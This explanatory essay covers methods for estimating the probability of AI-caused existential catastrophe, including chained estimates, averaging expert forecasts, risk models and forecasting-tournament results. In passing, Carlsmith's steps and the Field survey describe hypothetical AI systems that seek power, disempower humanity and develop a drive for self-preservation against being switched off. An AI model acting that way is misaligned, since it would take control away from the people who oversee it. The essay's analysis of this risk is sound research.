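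Being forced to choose also doesn't give someone a reason to assign a probability. A hiker at an unmarked fork has to go left or right, but going left does not show that she thinks the left path is more likely to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the same difficulty for people who must state betting prices. Suppose someone has to price a ticket that pays a dollar if the billionth digit of pi is even. Any price between zero and a dollar guarantees a loss against a bookmaker who knows the digit. A price of zero or a dollar might be exactly right, but it would poorly reflect what the person believes. People who can refuse to bet avoid this problem, and may reasonably decline both to buy and to sell at any price within some range.

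The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* quotes a colleague's more modest argument that, since people will weigh likelihoods vaguely anyway, writing the probabilities down should improve their thinking. The power-grid example supports this, because writing the numbers down exposed a mistake. The Violet Hour replies that the benefit depends on already having a reasonably accurate picture of the situation. Somebody who sits down at a poker table without knowing what a deck of cards is could assign probabilities to whatever they imagine might happen next and choose the action with the highest expected value, but it would be wiser to ask about the rules. This confused player also has to act, so the argument from forced choice cannot settle whether people thinking about superintelligence understand their situation well enough for the numbers to help.

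### Nonexistent, unknown or too vague

Critics of extinction probability estimates tend to conflate three claims that each need different support: that extinction has no probability, that it has one but nobody knows it, and that people know it too imprecisely to use it.

An event that has never happened has no probability in the sense of a frequency, but neither does the next election. Both can still have one in the sense of a credence, or degree of belief. A more ordinary reason for a probability not to exist is that the question is incomplete. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noted that one can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but cannot ask how likely AI is to kill everyone if people do nothing, because without people there would be no AI. Companies also make their systems more controllable to sell them, so there is no clear line between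 normal development and extra safety work. A forecaster might give a low P(doom) because they expect governments to act in time. If governments took that number as a reason not to act, it would no longer be correct.

Calling the probability unknown assumes that a correct figure exists. That figure could be a physical tendency, or it could be the degree to which the present evidence supports the claim, regardless of what anyone believes. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends probabilities of the second kind. In a criminal case, for example, the evidence may point strongly to one suspect even if every detective is convinced that another did it. Other philosophers doubt that evidence always determines a number. Suppose two experts share all their evidence but give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. If the evidence determines a number, at least one of them is wrong, and finding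 the mistake is worth some effort. Otherwise, both may be reasonable, and averaging their estimates would not bring anyone closer to the truth.

Whether a probability is too vague to use depends on the decision. Bostrom's basic timing model counts only people now alive. If safety work cuts the risk from a launch by 10% a year, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately whenever the risk is below 18.6%. An estimate of 0.4% to 3% is therefore precise enough, because the whole range is below that threshold. With an estimate of 5% to 50%, the best choice could be anything from launching today to waiting nine years.

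## What goes wrong when an estimate is built from smaller estimates?

A range of 5% to 50% is too wide for many decisions, and forecasters who want to narrow it often split the catastrophe into steps. They estimate the first step, then the second on the assumption that the first has happened, and so on. Multiplying the results gives the probability of the whole chain. For three steps, the rule is

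P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes six steps by which power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table gives his probabilities and shows how the overall estimate changes if each of the first five is ten percentage points lower or higher.

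| Step, given the steps before it | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
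| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Nobody can judge such steps to within ten percentage points, yet changes of that size change the final estimate by a factor of more than six. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Anyone who now treats the first step as certain gets 7.9% by multiplying the other five.

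Reviewers of the report disagreed much more widely. Thorstad's numbers for the six steps multiply to about 0.00002%, mainly because he gave the third step a 0.1% chance and the fifth a 0.5% chance.

### Trump's six stages

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which makes 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

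Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people underestimate how much the early steps should change their view of the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Every step looks 50% likely on its own, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true probability is

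½ × 0.9^6 + ½ × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%

The multiplication rule still works if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the rest about 90% each. Multiplied together with the first step's 50%, these give 27%. This is difficult to do because people have to revise their views this far after only imagining that the first step happened.

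The second explanation is that other routes may lead to the same outcome. Somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, for instance, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the product of his estimates a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The third problem is that people prefer middling probabilities. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, made this point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so three steps produce an answer near 12.5% and six produce one near 1.6%, whatever the subject. When Soares tested himself with quick guesses, he got 77% from a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% from the six-step version, although he was trying to avoid the error.

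The effect also depends on which outcome one splits up. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), AI turns out to be fairly easy to control (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, which is about fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate, though the individual numbers look as modest as his.

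### What a single guess hides

Carlsmith replies that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can leave the same steps unstated without removing them. Some events require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Splitting this example into parts is the right way to see how unlikely it is. He thinks the skill lies in choosing steps that match the structure of the problem. If one underlying fact affects several steps, as with AI that is hard to control, that fact should be its own step.

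Some evidence suggests that direct guesses have the opposite fault. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and do not adjust far enough. For example, six steps with a 90% chance each have only a 53% chance of all succeeding. Kahneman also reported that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things happens, which supports Yudkowsky's point about other routes.

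Silver's mistake is a poor reason to stop splitting predictions into stages. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that long campaigns eliminate most outsiders, and that anyone who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier candidates such as Herman Cain. One failed forecast cannot show that 2% was wrong, although the gap between 25% and 74% later in the race is stronger evidence of an error.

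*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up the chances of many routes to an outcome makes it look too likely if each estimate is slightly high. If ten separate routes each have a 1% chance and someone gives each 3%, the total comes to 30% instead of 10%.

A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly, then from the steps that would lead to it, then from the steps that would lead to survival, and looking for the reason if the answers differ. Comparing the answers exposes a result that depends mainly on the choice of steps, but it does not show which answer is right.

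### Two ways to average

Forecasters who disagree may still need to give a single number. Suppose one puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 30%. The arithmetic mean is about 15%.

The main alternative is to average the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are about 0.001 and 0.43. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.021, or a probability of 2%. The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of seven.

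(Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would be a mistake. If one person gives a coin a 99% chance of heads and another gives it 1%, that method makes heads about 10% likely and tails about 10% likely too. With odds, each comes out at 50%.)

Which average is right depends on what the numbers describe. If they are the risks in two equally likely situations, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean. If a coin toss decides whether humanity faces a risk of 0.1% or 30%, the overall risk is about 15%, and anyone who offered bets on catastrophe at odds implying a 2% risk would expect to lose money.

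If the numbers are instead two people's estimates from the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is often better than the arithmetic mean. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%, but one person's estimate is ten times too low, at 0.1%, and the other's is ten times too high, at 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. Such errors are likely in estimates with many steps because, as titotal notes, multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to spread the results over many orders of magnitude.

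The geometric mean, however, is very sensitive to extreme estimates. Pooling Carlsmith's 5% with Thorstad's 0.00002% gives 0.01%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 2.5%. If Thorstad's figure had two more zeros after the decimal point, the geometric mean would fall by another factor of ten and the arithmetic mean would hardly change, even though nobody can tell two such tiny probabilities apart.

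A decision may call for both the geometric and the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of people's estimates can serve as a central estimate, but that estimate could be wrong. If someone thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, they should use the arithmetic mean, 3.7%, in an expected-value calculation.

### "Dissolving" the risk

The difference between these averages largely explains the low estimate in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay. It estimated a 1.6% chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents sufficiently advanced AI. The essay was an entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund whose own estimate was about 15%.

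Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree, estimated the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, each conditional on the ones before. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The geometric mean of the results' odds gave the headline figure of 1.6%.

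The results are low because a later step cannot make up for an unlikely one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the product at 1.3%. One very low number therefore almost always keeps the estimated risk low, and the estimate is high only when the numbers are high at every step.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. Scott Alexander explained their idea by imagining that God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that none exist, so we should not be surprised to find none.

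Readers objected that this reasoning does not carry over to averaging probabilities. If God tossed a coin to choose between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction, the chance of extinction would be 18%. In about 5% of the essay's own simulations, the risk was at least 50%. If the simulations represent situations we might be in, these alone contribute 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% to the total, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 results was 9.65%.

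The author answered that the spread matters more than any average, and that neither mean can replace it. That is a reasonable defence of the essay but not of its headline, because an expected-value calculation needs the arithmetic mean. A reader who used 1.6% would undervalue, by a factor of six, a safety programme that removed a fixed share of the risk.

Even the 9.65% depends on drawing each step's answer from a different person, as if the answers were unrelated. That assumption is probably false, because someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others. Suppose an optimist gives two steps 10% each and a pessimist gives them 90% each. Their products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 25%. The author concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. It is also sensitive to outliers.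 When the author removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean was about 7%.

The survey is more useful as a test of the multiple-stage objection, because respondents also estimated the catastrophe directly. Their average direct estimate was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% when their estimates for the steps were combined. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, far less than in Silver's case. However, people may have adjusted their answers to make them consistent.

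The author is right that the spread can affect what one should do. Replying to a reader, he compared the situation with buying a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the real risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the rest, the buyer should find out who did the wiring before doing anything else. Learning whether AI is hard to control may be similarly valuable, but the survey cannot show how much anyone could learn. The simulation treats an answer of 50% the same way whether the person thinks the matter is already settled and research would reveal how, or thinks it depends on events nobody can predict.

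### If the argument is wrong

A single estimate also needs averaging, because the reasoning behind it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

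Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound adds about 10^-9 to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility of a flaw.

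This makes extremely small probabilities hard to justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped analyse the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. A number that small has almost no effect on the total unless the chance of a flaw is comparably small.

Retractions give some evidence of how often arguments contain flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Theories and models also fail. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted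 an explosion of four to eight megatons, but it produced 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Long arguments have more places for errors. One safety analysis of an earlier collider put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year, but its argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one.

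The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues asked how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society tolerates at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They found no good reason to believe it was that low, and wanted more analysis before physicists relied on the safety report.

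That puts too much weight on not knowing the number. A flaw in an argument for safety is not usually evidence of danger, so the sensible value for this term is the estimate one would have made without the argument. The earlier collider, for example, had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety analysis relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence, since nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected the error and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

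A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Physicists used three successive arguments that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe: that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep an electric charge and known cosmic-ray effects indicate that charged ones are harmless, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

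Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong changes moderate estimates much less than extreme ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly flawed. If the risk in that case is 1%, his 5% estimate becomes 3.8%, and if it is 20%, his estimate becomes 9.5%. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% changes far more. A 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong and the risk is then 5% raises it to 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his figure. Estimates from people who are almost certain of doom also fall once they allow for mistakes in their own arguments.

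### Newer risk models

Researchers have since tried to build more rigorous models, partly because laws and voluntary commitments now call for AI developers to assess catastrophic risks but don't specify how. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports on a workshop of 22 experts. It compares two leading proposals, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and another that uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk.

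A Bayesian network is a diagram of events, with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each event showing its probability given its causes. In the example about controlling AI, where the six steps tend to happen together, the modeller adds "AI is hard to control" as an event with arrows to all six, and the network gives the correct 27% instead of 1.6%. A network can also include several routes to the same catastrophe. When new evidence arrives, such as a test showing that an AI system can carry out part of a cyberattack, the network updates the probabilities of the events connected to it.

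A network needs many more numbers, though. An event with six possible causes, each either present or absent, needs up to 64 probabilities. When data are scarce, experts have to supply most of them, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent failure or a widely discussed danger. A network can keep their guesses consistent, but cannot correct a bias they all share or add a cause none of them suggested.

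Jackson and colleagues trace much of this work back to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which calculated the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Such methods depend on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail, which is much easier for a reactor than for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Researchers still don't know how to cover the whole range of risks, obtain reliable inputs or validate the results.

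The review concentrates on AI-assisted cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. Modellers can compare their estimates for cyberattacks with tests and real incidents, and correct the steps that prove wrong. They can check some of the early steps in an estimate of extinction the same way, but they still have to rely on judgement for the probabilities of the last steps.

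## Can a track record show whose estimates to trust?

If the last steps of an estimate rest on judgement, it matters whose judgement it is. In forecasting contests about world politics, people who were accurate before tend to stay accurate. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. Philip Tetlock's research identified a group of people, now known as superforecasters, who were unusually accurate on questions that mostly resolved within two years.

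Measuring accuracy requires a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry, and scores closer to zero are better.

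Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score if they report what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster's credence is q but they report p. Their expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. A rule that used the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because someone 70% confident of rain would do best to report 100%. According to Witkowski (2021), meteorologists developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and compare forecasters.

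Scoring rules measure forecasts against outcomes, but if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also point out that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and early events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

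### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results it published in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, most of them on one of these risks. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

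The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. They explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote over five million words. The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described these arrangements in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

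For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they earned rewards for accurate predictions. If the others are trying hard to find the truth and nobody can see their answers, the best way to predict them may be to try hard to find the truth oneself. The institute's researchers tested this on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded for being close to the outcome, and a third were rewarded for being close to the superforecasters. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

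In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor question whether this success carries over to AI. They note that reciprocal scoring assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other's answers. More effort may not help if there is little evidence to find, and anyone who enters a similar tournament now can start from the published medians. These objections have less force against the 2022 figures, because the estimates people usually quote are the participants' own answers, for which they received no reward.

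Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median estimates for AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, eight times the superforecasters' median, but the experts disagreed even more with one another. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, so the 3% is a poor summary of what AI experts think. Among superforecasters, the bottom quarter gave practically zero and the top quarter gave 1% or more.

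The experts' estimates were higher mainly for dangers without a long record. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Both also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Four months of argument

Before the discussions, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, these were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Even this change may not be due to persuasion. News during those months could have reassured the experts, and about half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

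The discussions varied in quality. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, complained that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, although he saw only a small part of the tournament.

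A 2023 follow-up makes shallow debate a less likely explanation for the lack of agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their estimates.

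The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics mostly expected disaster to take longer, which is a reason to hurry less over safety research but hardly a reason to neglect it.

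Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the tournament's stalemate. They suggest that forecasters run little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome when it lies in the distant future, so they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. The explanation is plausible, but it applies to stubborn sceptics as much as to stubborn pessimists and doesn't show which group is mistaken.

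### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
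| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios together would be a mistake because the results were not independent. The same rapid progress in language models led to all four.

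On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only on AI.

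Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that users of these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than experts. The tournament's results so far do not support that preference.

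Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula also implies that humanity will never die out, so success on questions like these is little evidence that a person can judge the risk of extinction.

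The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

This doesn't show that all the long-run estimates are equally good. The test could have separated worried participants from unworried ones only if their short-run forecasts differed, and mostly they didn't. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI than about its dangers. Two people who both gave some AI result a 20% chance of happening by 2025 receive the same score, even if one thinks extinction is ten times as likely as the other does. With only 38 questions and participants who were all fairly skilled, the institute could also have missed a modest relationship.

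The result gives no support to a sceptic who says that the tournament's best forecasters were the least worried, or to a pessimist who says they were the most worried. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress does not settle whose estimates to trust either, because their estimates of extinction stayed well below the experts' even when they assumed faster progress. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

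### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records would be of little use even with far more data. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event. Another forecaster, G, matches F except that G never gives a probability below 1%, even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They assume the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that F will get the better score.

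The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and only slightly on those. If ε is this floor of 0.01, F's expected advantage on those rare events is roughly ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, it is roughly ε² and ε³, or 10^-4 and 10^-6. Luck makes an average of N scores vary by about √(0.1/N), so for F's advantage to stand out, N has to be about 1/ε⁴ = 10^8 under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ = 10^12 under the Brier rule.

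However, the thought experiment has F and G forecast different sets of events, which adds a lot of noise. If both answer the same questions, as in a tournament, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck on those questions cancels out. Repeating the calculation on this assumption gives a requirement of about 100,000 forecasts under either rule. About 1,000 of these concern events with a probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need only about 1,000 questions. Around five of the events would happen. G would score better than F on those five but slightly worse on each of the others, and F would come out ahead about 95% of the time.

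Narayanan and Kapoor's point is stronger for smaller probabilities. If G's floor were one in a million, the test would need about ten million events, each less likely than that. Nobody will ever have a track record that distinguishes a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

The dispute about AI, though, is largely about percentages. Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a series a 3% chance and another gives each 0.38%. On average, it would take about 160 independent events to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 if it is right, and about 80 to favour the higher figure by as much if that one is right. A scoring rule can detect errors of this size, but there are no 160 events comparable to extinction from AI, which is the problem of the missing reference class again. Waiting won't help much either, because humanity's survival until 2100 would favour the superforecasters'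 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1.

People seem to handle small probabilities badly. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated the chance of rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. The institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was first 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying from lightning, and asked again. Their median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

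The second answer is not obviously better. When the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained. Comparisons can also raise estimates. Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. An institute employee expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, but nobody had tested this by the time of Karger's interview in 2024. If the format lowered the experts' answers even tenfold, it would change them more than four months of argument did.

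Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an uncertain forecaster will report the high end of a range. But as they say in a footnote, the best report under a proper scoring rule is the mean of the range. The mean may be higher than the middle figure, but it is the right number for an expected-value calculation.

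### Estimates since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its May and June survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. "Slowly" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapidly" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. The 2022 figure of 12% came from different people and wasn't conditional on the pace of AI progress, so the new numbers don't show that experts have become less worried.

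Superforecasters have changed their views of AI considerably, so anyone who cites their 2022 forecasts as evidence that AI will develop slowly is citing a view they no longer hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with those given nine months later. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters' answers rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for human-level AI, assuming it arrives this century, is now 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. They see a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

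Other surveys give very different impressions of the near future. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be about 85%. The institute's experts gave answers that imply only about a 16% chance of their much smaller harm event by 2031. The gap must be partly due to how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritizing risks from AI* includes a million deaths, but also a loss of $100 billion or large "intangible impacts" on civilisation. Neither the 85% nor the 16% is close to being an estimate of the chance of extinction.

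Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their level of concern. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

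Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field infers that people communicating about AI safety should explain such concepts first. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes anyone more concerned. The long debates between sceptics and concerned forecasters suggest that explanation alone may have little effect.

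### Who agrees to answer?

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. Every survey on this subject has a similar problem, which can bias the answers in either direction.

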